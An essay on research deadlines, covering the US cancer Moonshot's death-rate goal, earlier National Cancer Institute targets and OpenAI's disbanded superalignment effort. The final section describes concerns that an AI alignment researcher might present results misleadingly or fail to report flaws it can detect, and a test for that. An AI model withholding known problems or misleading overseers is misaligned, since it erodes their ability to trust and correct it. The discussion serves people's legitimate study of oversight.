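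Halfway through, the institute had spent nearly $1 billion on more than 240 research projects. In their progress report, *The Cancer Moonshot*, institute director Sharpless and deputy director Singer judged the work by three aims: faster discovery, more collaboration and better data sharing. They reported that 70,000 people had used the programme's data systems in 2020 and that more than 50 cancer centres had added programmes to help patients stop smoking.

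The Congressional Research Service, which does not run the programme, counted thousands of publications, 49 clinical trials and more than 30 patent filings in the first four years. It said the full effect on patients' health was unknown, and noted that some drugs based on research from the early 1970s had taken decades to be approved.

George Demetri, a Harvard oncologist who had helped to set the Moonshot's priorities, gave it a mixed review in the Harvard Gazette's *Bringing the cancer fight back down to earth* (2022). He credited it with new tools, such as a needle-like device that tests several drugs at once inside a tumour. He had also hoped for medical records that researchers could combine and study, but saw little improvement there. None of these reviewers estimated how many years of progress the programme had made.

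### Halving the death rate

When Biden relaunched the Moonshot as president in February 2022, he promised to cut "today's age-adjusted death rate from cancer by at least 50 percent" over 25 years. Norman Sharpless, the institute's director, told his advisers that this meant going from 146 deaths per 100,000 people to 73, according to The Cancer Letter's *NCI starts to unpack Biden’s Moonshot 2.0 goal* (2022). He called the target "very achievable" and considered the death rate a good measure because the government collects it every year and earlier diagnosis alone cannot improve it. On the day of the relaunch, Biden also set a second goal, to improve the experience of patients and their families, but it had no measure.

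Even a precise target is easy to misquote. *Estimated US Cancer Deaths Prevented*, a study that modelled the benefits of screening, describes the aim as halving the number of deaths rather than the death rate. Halving the number would be much harder because the population is growing and ageing. *Meeting the Healthy People 2020 Objectives to Reduce Cancer Mortality* (Weir, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) found that the number of cancer deaths among black and white Americans rose between 1975 and 2009 even though the age-adjusted rates fell.

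If the rate falls by a fraction *r* every year, the total fall after *n* years is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

The table applies this to a starting rate of 146.

| Yearly fall | Total fall after 25 years | Deaths per 100,000 after 25 years | Years needed to halve the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% (the pace of 2000–2015) | 30% | 103 | 49 |
| 2.3% (the pace of 2016–2019) | 44% | 82 | 30 |
| 2.73% | 50% | 73 | 25 |

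Each year's fall is a percentage of a smaller number than the year before, so multiplying 2.3% by 25 to get 57.5% overstates the total fall and makes the country look as if it were already ahead of schedule.

The word "today's" leaves the starting year somewhat open to argument. Sharpless's 146 was the rate for 2019, but the 25 years began in 2022. If declines between those years count toward the target, the country has 28 years to halve the rate, and a decline of about 2.4% a year would be enough.

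### Where the 44% comes from

A year after Sharpless called the target very achievable, a team led by researchers at his own institute projected that the country would miss it. Shiels and her colleagues used death certificates from 2000 to 2019 to measure trends in the death rate for all cancers combined and for the six types that caused the most deaths. Shiels explains in *Analysis Shows Cancer Death Rates Must Decline Faster to Reach ‘Moonshot’ Goal* (Jungmeyer, 2023) that they assumed the overall rate would keep falling by 2.3% a year from 2022 to 2047, which gives the projected 44% decline.

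The trends for each type, from the National Cancer Institute's *NCI study outlines opportunities to achieve President Biden’s Cancer Moonshot goal*, differ widely.

| Cancer | Yearly change in death rate | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Lung | −4.7% | 2014–2019 |
| Colorectal | −2.0% | 2010–2019 |
| Breast | −1.2% | 2013–2019 |
| Prostate | −0.6% | 2013–2019 |
| Liver | −0.5% | 2016–2019 |
| Pancreas | +0.2% | 2006–2019 |
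| All other types | −1.7% | 2016–2019 |

Four years is a short period from which to project 25, because trends can change quickly. The death rate from prostate cancer, for example, fell by 3.4% a year until 2013 but by only 0.6% a year after that.

The projection also depends heavily on lung cancer, which will matter less to the total as fewer people die of it. Suppose lung cancer accounts for a quarter of the death rate and falls by 4.7% a year, while everything else falls by 1.5%. The overall rate then falls by 2.3% in the first year, as in the projection. After 25 years, lung cancer is down by 70% and the rest by 31%, for a total fall of 41%. By then the overall rate is falling by only 1.9% a year. Even a 44% fall would require faster progress against some of the other cancers.

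Shiels thought the target might still be achievable if more people benefited from methods that already work. Her team's suggestions included less smoking, more colonoscopies, wider use of hormone therapy for breast cancer, and finding and treating more hepatitis infections, which can cause liver cancer. Monica Bertagnolli, who had succeeded Sharpless, said up to 30% of cancer deaths were related to smoking, according to Healio's *Cancer death rates ‘must decline faster’ to achieve Moonshot goal* (2023). The team also wanted new drugs and screening tests, particularly for diseases such as pancreatic cancer, where existing methods have achieved little.

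### The earlier attempts to halve the rate

The National Cancer Institute had already tried once to halve the cancer death rate. In January 1984, The Cancer Letter's *NCI Committed To 50 Percent Mortality Reduction By 2000* reported the new goal, which was to be measured against the 1980 rate. According to *The Next Fifteen Years*, a report from the Association of Community Cancer Centers (ACCC), half of the reduction was to come from prevention and screening and half from treatment.

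The institute set numerical objectives for prevention, screening and treatment and linked them to expected changes in deaths, as The Cancer Letter described. It priced the goal at nearly $1.5 billion in fiscal 1986, rising to more than $2 billion in 1990, according to The Cancer Letter's *NCI Details How Year 2000 Goal Can Be Reached*.

This target was better specified than the Moonshot's, with a baseline, a date, intermediate measures and a budget. But the death rate was still rising when the institute announced the target. To reach half the 1980 level in the remaining 16 years, the rate would have had to start falling immediately by more than 4% a year. It peaked in 1991 and then fell by less than 1% a year for the rest of the decade, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Treating Cancer as a Public Health Problem*. In 2000 it was about 4% below its 1980 level.

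Critics could judge the institute by its own measure. In 1986 Bailar and Smith argued in the New England Journal of Medicine that the age-adjusted death rate for all cancers was the best single measure of progress. By that measure, they wrote, "we are losing the war against cancer". They acknowledged progress against several uncommon cancers, but wanted researchers to focus less on treatment and more on prevention.

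Defenders of the cancer programme replied that the data, which ended in 1982, came too early to show the benefits of recent treatments, such as those for breast cancer. Bailar and Smith answered that most people who die of cancer do so within two or three years of diagnosis. If survival had improved greatly by 1981, the death rate for 1983 should have shown it, and it didn't. Their answer is strong for treatment but doesn't apply to prevention, since someone who stops smoking may avoid a cancer that would have appeared decades later.

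Combining all cancers in one figure also hid the reason for the rise. In 1988 Lester Breslow of UCLA calculated that smoking-related cancers in people aged 55 and over would probably outweigh progress against every other kind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Deaths From Smoking Still Increasing*. So the combined figure could still rise while doctors got better at treating many cancers. Breslow's analysis supported Bailar and Smith's call for more prevention.

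In *Cancer Undefeated*, Bailar (1997) and the medical student Heather Gornik looked at newer figures. They found that the death rate was "now barely declining" (University of Chicago Chronicle, 1997) and saw no reason to expect a large fall by 2000.

A year earlier, the American Cancer Society had challenged the country to halve the cancer death rate between 1990 and 2015. Biden would later promise the same 50% cut in 25 years, and both targets required an average fall of about 2.7% a year. In 2003 the National Cancer Institute also chose 2015 as the deadline for its far more ambitious goal of eliminating deaths from cancer.

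The society's baseline was favourable because the death rate was close to its peak in 1990. Jemal, Ward and Thun (2010) report in *Declining Death Rates Reflect Progress against Cancer* that the death rate among men in 2006 was 21% lower than in 1990 but only 11% lower than in 1970. Among women, it was 12% lower than in 1991 and 6% lower than in 1970. Choosing the baseline afterwards can therefore roughly double the apparent progress.

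Even with its favourable baseline, the society fell well short of its target. The death rate in 2015 was 26% lower than in 1990, a fall of about 1.2% a year, according to the review by the American Cancer Society (2016), which estimated the 2015 rate from the trend since 2010. Death rates fell by 53% for prostate cancer, by almost as much for colorectal cancer in both sexes, and by 39% for breast cancer. Lung cancer deaths fell by 45% among men but only 8% among women, who had generally taken up smoking later. For all remaining cancers, the fall was 13% among men and 17% among women.

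The reviewers described the result as a "glass half full" and credited tobacco control, earlier detection and better treatment. They concluded that a goal should aim beyond what would happen anyway, but not be so unrealistic that it paralyses people. The society was assessing its own goal, so the cheerful tone is not surprising, but it did publish the shortfall beside the original number. A shortfall would have been harder to show against a goal of "a decade's progress".

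The society used a different method to set its next target, a 40% cut between 2015 and 2035. It applied the favourable trends among college graduates to everyone (American Cancer Society, 2019). The rate would have to fall by about 2.5% a year, which is still ambitious, but there is some evidence that this can be done because part of the population is already doing it. It is still unclear whether any policy can give everyone else the graduates' advantages, which include smoking less and having better access to care.

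A target can also be too low. Healthy People 2020, a set of federal health targets, called for cuts of 10% to 15% in the death rates of selected cancers between 2007 and 2020. If the overall cancer death rate had kept falling by 1.4% a year, it would have dropped by 17% over those 13 years. A target like this is easy to check, but meeting it would be little evidence of extra effort.

### How much credit research deserves

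The cancer death rate has a serious weakness as a test of a research programme, because it also reflects decisions people made about smoking decades earlier. If the rate reaches 73 in 2047, part of the reason will be that many Americans quit smoking, or never started, before Biden announced the target.

Screening causes a similar problem. *Estimated US Cancer Deaths Prevented* calculates that raising the use of recommended screening by 10 percentage points would prevent thousands of deaths over the lifetimes of the people screened. Most of that benefit would come from tests doctors already have. Karen Emmons, a Harvard professor, told the Harvard Gazette that the country could prevent about half of all cancers by using what it already knows.

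Research and its application overlap. Researchers established that smoking causes cancer, and they also study how to help people quit. When Massachusetts began paying for such help through Medicaid, its insurance programme for people on low incomes, smoking among Medicaid patients fell from 40% to 28% in two years, according to Emmons. Any resulting drop in lung cancer would come much later, and the credit would be hard to divide between the scientists who tested the treatments and the officials who paid for them.

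A fairer test would compare the death rate with a forecast made at the start, such as the one by Shiels and her colleagues. They projected that existing trends would lower the rate from 146 deaths per 100,000 to about 82 by 2047. That is 64 of the 73 deaths per 100,000 that the target would eliminate, which leaves only about nine to attribute to additional effort. This comparison is also imperfect, because the existing trend depends on continued research, but it would at least stop a future president from claiming credit for the whole reduction.

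### Whether a date in 2047 binds anyone

Biden would be 104 when the Moonshot's target falls due, and the country will have held six presidential elections since he announced it. The White House announcement set no intermediate targets for the death rate, though they would have been easy to add. A steady percentage decline to 73 deaths per 100,000 passes through about 127 in 2027 and 111 in 2032. With those figures as targets, officials could have had to explain a shortfall within five years.

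Biden made a new White House Moonshot coordinator and a "Cancer Cabinet" of officials from across the government responsible for the goal. But both depended on the president, so a successor could abolish them without asking Congress.

The funding was no more secure, because the original seven years of it ended in September 2023, 19 months after the new target was set. Biden asked Congress to extend the programme and provide $2.9 billion for 2025 and 2026, but the Congressional Research Service reported that nobody had introduced a bill to do so. The National Cancer Institute had $117 million in leftover Moonshot money for 2024, and ARPA-H, a new federal agency for high-risk health research, committed $240 million to cancer. The Congressional Research Service also reported criticism that the relaunched Moonshot lacked a coherent strategy.

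Biden left office in January 2025, and his announcement is now on an archived government website. As of July 2026, the National Cancer Institute's *The Cancer Moonshot℠* was written in the past tense. It listed 250 research projects and described the goal as making a decade's worth of progress in five years, which nobody could check. It did not mention the checkable target of halving the death rate.

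The cancer death rate is still falling. By September 2026 it was 35% below its 1991 level, according to The Cancer Letter's *U.S. cancer death rate declined 35% since 1991* (2026). That is roughly 140 deaths per 100,000, down from a peak of about 216. National figures take a year or two to appear, so this probably describes 2024. If so, the rate has fallen by less than 1% a year since 2019, much more slowly than in the years used for the 44% projection. The pandemic may explain part of the slowdown, because Americans missed more than 9.5 million cancer screenings. To reach 73 by 2047, the rate would have to fall by about 2.8% a year.

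Congress increased the institute's budget by $128 million to $7.352 billion for fiscal 2026, according to The Cancer Letter's *The end of “more money, more people, more trials”* (2026), a sponsored article. Yet scientists found it harder to win grants. In early 2022 the institute was funding established researchers whose applications ranked in the top 9%. By January 2026 the cutoff was 4%, and cancer centres were using their own money to keep laboratories open, according to The Cancer Letter's *The Directors* (2026). One reason is that NIH has been paying for more grants in full at the start, which leaves less money for new ones.

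In October the institute's director, Anthony Letai, confirmed that the institute had paid out all its grant money for the year, according to The Cancer Letter's *Letai announces* (2026). It is operating under a temporary budget that expires on December 11, and the American Cancer Society's lobbying arm has asked Congress for an increase, according to The Cancer Letter's *ACS CAN urges lawmakers to increase NCI funding in next appropriations bill* (2026).

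## Retreating from a date: the 2015 cancer goal

The National Cancer Institute's goal of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015 began to fade while the man who had announced it was still in office, whereas the Moonshot's target of halving the death rate faded after a change of president. The Cancer Letter recorded most of the steps in the retreat from the 2015 goal.

Andrew von Eschenbach, a surgeon who had become the institute's director a year earlier, announced the goal on February 11, 2003, in the middle of a talk to its advisory board. According to The Cancer Letter's *NCI Director Sets A Goal* (2003), nobody on the board discussed it in the questions that followed. His two predecessors had set no deadlines for curing cancer. The institute had stopped mentioning its goal for 2000 well before that year, after critics accused it of promising too much.

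It is not clear why he chose 2015. The American Cancer Society, which he had been due to lead before he took the government job, was already aiming to halve the cancer death rate by that year. When the editors of The Cancer Letter asked why he needed to name a year, he said only that the institute had to set a timeline and commit to it.

### Why he thought it was feasible

Von Eschenbach said in his first speech that the goal was not to eliminate cancer itself. He explained his reasoning to Miller (2003) in an interview titled *2015*, which the institute published. Prevention would stop many cancers from starting, and earlier detection would catch others while doctors could still remove them. New treatments would control the rest, so that patients could live with cancer as people live with diabetes. He argued that this required neither a single cure nor a full understanding of the disease.

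Many cancer specialists already agreed with this strategy. In *Von Eschenbach Presents His "2015 Goal" As Logical Progression Of Cancer Program* (2003), The Cancer Letter's editors told von Eschenbach that what he described was uncontroversial until he added the date.

He justified the date by appealing to exponential growth, comparing knowledge about cancer to a penny that doubles every day and is worth only $82 after two weeks but more than $5 million on day 30. As evidence, he told Miller that the number of published papers on cancer had grown from about 130,000 in 1971 to almost 1.5 million. That is a doubling roughly every nine years, which would give researchers about two and a half times as many papers by 2015. Deaths also do not fall as fast as papers accumulate. The death rate fell by 1.4% a year between 2000 and 2015, a pace that would lower it by about 16% in twelve years.

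The penny comparison also made it hard to show he was wrong. In June 2003 he told the board that progress had reached about day 20. On day 20 the pennies are worth about $5,200, about a thousandth of their value on day 30, so years of slow progress would have fitted his theory.

Larry Norton, a breast cancer specialist on the board, offered better support for the goal. He pointed out that new drugs had quickly turned childhood leukaemia, Hodgkin's disease and testicular cancer from fatal diseases into mostly curable ones. But these are uncommon cancers, and the breakthroughs came at different times. The 2015 goal required similar success against every cancer within twelve years.

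Von Eschenbach also named methods that might help, including CT scans to find lung cancer early and vitamin E and selenium to prevent prostate cancer. In later trials, the scans reduced lung cancer deaths among heavy smokers by about 20% compared with chest X-rays, but the supplements did not prevent prostate cancer.

### What the advisers asked

The Cancer Letter's *NCI Director Defends Goal To Eliminate Suffering, Death From Cancer By 2015* (2003) reported that the board had many more questions in June. Ralph Freedman, a specialist in gynaecological cancers, wanted more realism for the sake of patients and their caregivers. Susan Love, a surgeon, asked how anyone would be able to say "We did it" in 2015. Von Eschenbach replied that the institute still had to develop the measures, but that deaths from cancer would ultimately fall to zero.

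Another member, Elmer Huerta, had heard from a man whose wife had died of cancer and who was alarmed that the institute might be giving up on a cure. Von Eschenbach said the institute still hoped to eliminate the disease in many patients. But he would not write a fixed plan, and he described his approach as "ready, fire, steer". John Niederhuber, the board's chairman, ended the discussion by pledging its support.

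Critics outside the board were blunter. Robert Cook-Deegan, a historian of science at Duke University, told The Cancer Letter in February that ending suffering from cancer seemed to require either preventing every case or having fully effective treatments for all of them. He feared the goal would invite "regret in 2016".

A more realistic target was available within weeks. *Money Would Speed Progress, NCI Says, But Backs Off Meeting 2015 Goal* (Goldberg, 2005) describes a 2003 report by the National Cancer Policy Board, an expert panel that advised Congress. The panel estimated that better prevention, mainly changes in behaviour such as giving up smoking, could reduce cancer mortality by 29% by 2015. The institute could have adopted that figure and let others check it.

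### From commitment to vision

Von Eschenbach changed how he described the goal several times in 2003. In February he said he was laying out a "commitment". In May, when The Cancer Letter asked him whether 2015 was a goal or a promise, he called it an attainable goal and said he was promising his own steadfast commitment to reaching it. In August he wrote in a National Cancer Institute article that the goal was not a promise, and closed the article by calling a world without the burden of cancer "a vision taking shape as a plan".

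The May answer was sensible, because a director can promise effort but not a discovery. But it left nobody accountable for the result, and the director kept saying publicly that the institute could reach the goal by 2015.

### An offer to finish by 2010

In April 2005 Senator Arlen Specter asked von Eschenbach whether more money could bring the date forward to 2010. Specter chaired the subcommittee that drafts the institute's budget and was having chemotherapy for Hodgkin's disease. Von Eschenbach said he could not predict how much sooner the work would finish.

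Specter asked again on May 11. This time von Eschenbach told him that by 2015 nobody who heard the words "You have cancer" would suffer or die from it. He said going faster would cost about $600 million a year on top of the institute's $4.8 billion budget. When Specter asked whether the extra money would move the date to 2010, von Eschenbach replied that it would "accelerate the pace of progress and close that gap, in my opinion".

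His written answer, which NIH and the health department reviewed, came out in July. In it, he put the cost at $4.2 billion over five years, up 40% from $3 billion about two months earlier, and conceded that the goal "may not be fully achievable by 2010". The money would now only bring the institute closer to meeting the earlier date.

Specter's question was hard to answer well because an official who wants a larger budget can hardly tell the senator who controls it that more money would make no difference to the date. The exchange drew attention to the goal just as the institute was retreating from 2010. That summer, House and Senate committees endorsed the 2015 goal for the first time, and the senators requested a formal report on how to reach it by 2010. NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni, was more distant, calling the goal the institute's "way to energize their field".

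### Survival or deaths

At the May hearing, von Eschenbach said that two out of three cancer patients survived and that he intended to raise this to three out of three. He was using the five-year survival rate, the share of patients still alive five years after diagnosis. In July the institute added that raising the rate to 90% by 2010 could save another 850,000 lives. But five-year survival was too slow a measure for this deadline, as it had been for the 1976 one, because patients who reached the five-year mark in 2010 would have been diagnosed in 2005.

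Even a five-year survival rate of 100% would not have met the goal, because patients can die of cancer in the sixth year. Earlier diagnosis can also raise the rate without delaying any deaths. A man whose tumour will kill him at 70 regardless of treatment counts as a five-year survivor if doctors find it when he is 63, but not if they find it when he is 67.

Screening can also find tumours that would never have caused harm. If 40 of 100 patients with a dangerous cancer live for five years, the survival rate is 40%. If doctors also diagnose 100 people with harmless tumours, 140 of 200 patients survive and the rate rises to 70%, even though the same 60 people still die.

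Three physicians, Steven Woloshin, Lisa Schwartz and Gilbert Welch, told Goldberg that this problem had badly distorted the figures. They had compared changes in survival and mortality since 1950 for the most common cancers in the United States and found no relationship between them. Stomach cancer had the largest fall in mortality, although its five-year survival rate rose only from 12% to 19%. Survival rose from 40% to 94% for prostate cancer and from 49% to 88% for melanoma, but death rates for both were stable or rising.

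Five-year survival works well for comparing treatments in a trial that randomly assigns patients after diagnosis, because everyone's five years start at the same point, but it is a poor measure of a country's progress over decades in which doctors have changed how they look for cancer.

### How the goal faded

In September 2005 President George W. Bush made von Eschenbach acting head of the FDA as well. Von Eschenbach remained committed to the 2015 goal, but he acknowledged in the National Cancer Institute's *Cancer Center Directors Helping to Chart Path to 2015* that many cancer center directors thought the timeline too ambitious. The Nobel laureate biologist Paul Nurse wrote in January 2006 that no one could justify the goal "even as a statement of aspiration" (Goldberg and Goldberg, 2006, *As Von Eschenbach Prepares For New Assignment, 2015 Goal Faces Uncertainty*).

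The National Cancer Institute (NCI) built its strategic plan around the goal anyway. It released the plan in March 2006 as *The NCI Strategic Plan for Leading the Nation To Eliminate the Suffering*, leaving the date out of the title. Under the heading "Our Vision", the plan still described a nation free from suffering and death due to cancer by 2015. It listed 50 strategies but gave no funding for them.

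The goal had already affected budgets. Goldberg and Goldberg reported that for two years von Eschenbach had cut the budgets of the institute's divisions by 5% to pay for work toward the goal. He was also moving money into fields such as nanotechnology and proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, while ordinary grants became harder to win. This is more direct evidence that a public deadline redirected research than anything from the 1976 campaign, though he might have favoured the same fields without a deadline.

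*Alliteration And Prayer Were His Tools For Making Progress Possible For People* (Goldberg, 2006) collects his statements on the goal. In June 2003, he told the board, "We have within our grasp the resources and the tools," and acknowledged that the years of double-digit budget increases were over. Yet in February 2006, with budgets shrinking, he said the goal had depended on a business plan in which the institute's resources kept increasing. He also said the institute was struggling with whether the date would be "2015, 2014, or 2016", but that nobody questioned the destination.

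On March 6, speaking to an industry group as head of the FDA, he said that he would personally like nobody to suffer or die from cancer in 2015. The next day he gave the National Cancer Institute's staff what they called his usual sermon about the goal. In his farewell message, the institute's *Progress and Opportunity*, he maintained that the goal was within reach, but added that "we are defined not by goals, but by accomplishments".

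By May he had stopped mentioning the goal in his FDA speeches, and officials at the institute were becoming reluctant to bring it up, Goldberg reported. But he defended the 2015 goal again in a journal article that year, *Progress With a Purpose*.

Niederhuber, who had pledged the board's support in 2003, succeeded von Eschenbach. In September 2006 he said he would abandon the layer of deputies von Eschenbach had installed and work directly with the division heads (Goldberg and Goldberg, 2006, *Niederhuber Favors Hands-On Management, Revives Old NCI Organizational Structure*). Von Eschenbach had organized those deputies around his strategy for reaching the goal, so the change removed part of the structure supporting it, but it does not show what Niederhuber had come to think of the date.

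The next director, Harold Varmus, publicly rejected the goal before the deadline. He told Big Think that he was reluctant to criticize a predecessor but would do so because the goal created a "false aspiration". About 596,000 Americans died of cancer in 2015, compared with the 570,280 deaths the institute had expected in 2005, although the age-adjusted death rate had fallen.

### Honest revision and moving the goalposts

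People can honestly change a target when new evidence shows that it is out of reach, as long as they admit the change, explain what prompted it, and still let others judge the result against the original target. It is dishonest to make success easier to claim while suggesting that the target is the same.

From the start, von Eschenbach distinguished between eliminating cancer and eliminating deaths from it, so he was not changing the goal when he drew that distinction later. His retreat from 2010 was partly honest, in that the institute published the new wording within months, but it cited no scientific finding as the reason for the change.

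The use of survival rates is harder to defend. The goal was about deaths, which he had told his advisers would fall to zero. He had mentioned survival to them as an additional measure, but in the Senate he equated closing the survival gap with meeting the goal. The budget explanation has a similar problem, because he added the funding condition after money had become scarce.

Calling the goal a vision mainly made it less clear who would have to answer for a miss, since its stated outcome and date stayed the same. Over three years, von Eschenbach first softened the commitment, then relied on an easier measure, and only later loosened the date. Others who announce deadlines may retreat in the same order because people remember the date best, and anyone who watches only the date will notice such a retreat late.

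### Von Eschenbach looks back

*Andrew von Eschenbach and the Cancer Cure* (MedPage Today, 2016) reports that von Eschenbach considered his statement of the 2015 goal the biggest mistake of his life. He still believed in the idea but thought he had launched it poorly, like a surgeon who chose the right operation and performed it badly. "I screwed it up," he said. He thought his communications staff could have advised him better. He said he had meant controlling cancer, not curing it, and had not realized that nobody understood him.

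He was right that he had not promised a cure, but misunderstanding explains only part of the criticism. In 2003 he had repeatedly described his plan to control cancer, and well-informed critics who followed the argument still objected to the date. His assurance to Specter that nobody would die of the disease was also hard to misread.

Von Eschenbach told MedPage Today about a meeting with several prominent scientists, including David Baltimore, who had called the goal dangerous and irresponsible. He compared them to islanders who had only seen birds fly and would take forever to explain how a Boeing 747 reached Paris. He said he was asking them only to stop the plane from landing, which his five-year-old grandson could do with a few tools and 48 hours. By his account, Baltimore conceded that he might be right, and the scientists spent the next hour arguing about the best way to stop cancer.

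If he remembered the meeting correctly, the goal started the kind of discussion he wanted. But his comparison made the task sound much too easy, because a doctor has to stop a cancer without killing the patient, while a child can stop a plane by breaking it.

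## Dropping a deadline early: OpenAI's four-year alignment goal

The National Cancer Institute kept studying cancer after its officials stopped mentioning its 2015 deadline. By contrast, OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for its four-year alignment goal less than eleven months after announcing the goal. OpenAI hasn't missed the July 2027 deadline, which is still seven months away, but it has dropped the organized effort to meet it.

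### An AI system to do the research

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, announced the goal on July 5, 2023. They wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade. OpenAI relied on people to judge its models' answers during training, and they expected this to fail once the models were much smarter than the people judging them.

OpenAI proposed to build an AI system that could do alignment research roughly as well as a person, and then to run it on a huge amount of compute. Soon afterwards, in the podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike told the host, Daniel Filan, that he wanted to hand over at least 99% of his team's tasks to the system. If people had to do only 1% of the work, the same team could do up to 100 times as much. The system would work out how to align a better version of itself, and that version would do the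 same for its successor, until one of them could align superintelligence.

People would have to trust the first system before handing over so much work, because it might present its results misleadingly. Leike argued that research is easier to judge than to produce, so a person with an AI assistant could check work they could not check alone.

He also described a way to test the assistants. Researchers plant a subtle bug in a copy of some good code. They train a model to tell the good version from the flawed one, and separately ask it to criticize the code. If the model identifies the flawed version 90% of the time but mentions the bug in only 60% of its criticisms, it is failing to report many problems it can detect, and people should not rely on it as an assistant.

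The AI safety advocate Connor Leahy called the plan fundamentally flawed because the first human-level system could cause havoc before anyone could make it work on safety, the South China Morning Post reported. Filan raised the related concern that a system able to solve alignment would have to be creative, plan ahead and understand how AI systems go wrong, so making that system safe might already require solving most of the alignment problem.

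Leike replied that only experiments could show which abilities would arrive first. He thought the system could be useful without long-term goals of its own, because the team could give it small, separate tasks. Filan objected that one of those tasks, deciding what to study next, requires thinking about the overall goal. Leike agreed, but said people could supply the goal in their instructions. They disagreed about whether the plan was feasible, and nobody had evidence that could settle the question in 2023.

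### Why four years

Leike told Filan that the team wanted an ambitious goal that felt achievable and would still be useful if AI improved very quickly. Working backwards from July 2027, he said the team should mostly finish the automated researcher by mid-2026. By mid-2025, it should know which techniques could align that system, so that the remaining work would be mostly engineering.

These dates depended on other people making the models capable enough. The team had tried to use GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for alignment research and found that it wasn't very useful. Leike said that if progress was slow, the project might take longer, but the problem would also be less urgent. This is a sensible reason to move a date, but outsiders would have struggled to tell whether weak models or weak alignment research had caused a delay.

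Filan asked what would happen if the models were good enough but the alignment research fell behind. Leike said, "We have to tell the public that we haven't achieved our goal," and added that the team was accountable for it.

Leike also defended the requirement to convince outside researchers, telling Filan that it is easy to convince yourself of things you have an incentive to believe. He wanted independent auditors as well. If the team could not become very confident in a solution, OpenAI hoped its findings would at least help others plan.

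Few public research deadlines have been this well specified. Leike had publicly accepted responsibility, whereas nobody had to answer for the 1976 cancer resolution. He had also given a milestone that could have revealed a delay two years before the deadline. But OpenAI disbanded the team more than a year before that milestone was due.

### What the 20% meant

OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it could already use or had ordered. Leike called this "the largest investment in alignment ever made", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). He thought it was probably more than humanity had previously spent on alignment research. He told Filan that 20% was enough to show that OpenAI was serious, but that a much larger share would have raised doubts about whether the company could still train leading models.

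OpenAI did not say when the team would get the compute. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites one person familiar with the work, who said the promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% a year with most of the compute in the final year. The table compares these readings, counting the capacity OpenAI had secured by July 2023 as 100 units.

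| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Mostly in the final year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

If OpenAI meant to provide most of the compute in the final year, it owed the team almost nothing in the only year the team existed. Waiting would also have made the pledge easier to keep, because OpenAI kept adding capacity. If its capacity doubled every year, it would have had 800 units by July 2026, and 17 units would have been about 2% of that.

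Kahn's sources said that OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and gave the team far less than 20%. Researchers could ask for more between budgets, but leaders routinely turned this team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither responded to Kahn's questions. OpenAI had a good reason to save some of the compute, since the automated researcher would need most of it once it existed, but that doesn't explain why the company refused smaller requests in the meantime.

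The evidence for a compute shortage is fairly strong. About half a dozen sources reported one, though they spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Leike also wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed about when the shortage began.

### The end of the team

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted to fire him but said he regretted it after the staff rebelled, and Altman soon returned. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever played no further part in directing the team, which lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Five sources said the team's compute shortage then got worse, and another said the team had been short of compute from the start.

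The team did publish research. In a December 2023 paper, it used a weaker AI model to train a stronger one. The weaker model stood in for people and the stronger one for superintelligence. The stronger model often did better than the weaker one, which gave some reason to hope that people could train systems smarter than themselves. But a source told Kahn that the lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

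Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AI that was "both safe and beneficial", according to Fortune (2024). Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company.

The Blaze reported that Altman first responded that Leike was right and OpenAI had "a lot more to do". He and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later set out an approach that put more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work about future ones.

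OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its main research organization so that they would not be isolated. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took this argument seriously, though he thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. Leike's interview with Filan offers some support for it. Leike said that he valued working closely with other teams, and that work on aligning existing models had spread across OpenAI and involved more than a hundred people. But that work made ChatGPT a better product, while research on superintelligence had no customers and so was more likely to be neglected without its own team and budget.

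That summer, a group of US senators asked in a letter, published by Senator Schatz's office, whether OpenAI would dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research and, if not, what share it was dedicating. OpenAI replied that it had committed at least 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023 to AI safety over several years. It said that the commitment had always covered the whole company and that it was still keeping it.

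The 2023 announcement partly supports this reply. OpenAI had written that it expected many teams to contribute, and Leike had told Filan that the compute would go to his team's effort "or to the effort of aligning superintelligence". But the pledge was specifically for superintelligence alignment, and the announcement treated making current models safer as separate work. OpenAI made the pledge easier to keep by describing it as one for AI safety.

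OpenAI said in August 2026 that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute use, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). Such monitoring could count toward an AI safety pledge, but it isn't the research that OpenAI promised to support in 2023.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded another safety team in July 2026, the preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

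### The goal without the team

The team's early end is weak evidence about whether anyone could solve alignment in four years. In the simple model used earlier for the AIDS vaccine, suppose there is an even chance that the approach works and the average wait is ten years. Ten months without success would lower that chance only from 50% to about 48%. The refused requests and the resignations are much better evidence about OpenAI's priorities.

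OpenAI's current chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (September 2026) that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. He expects the hardest part of alignment to be getting models to apply human values in situations unlike those in their training, and he doubts that researchers will soon have a satisfactory theory of this without help from more powerful AI.

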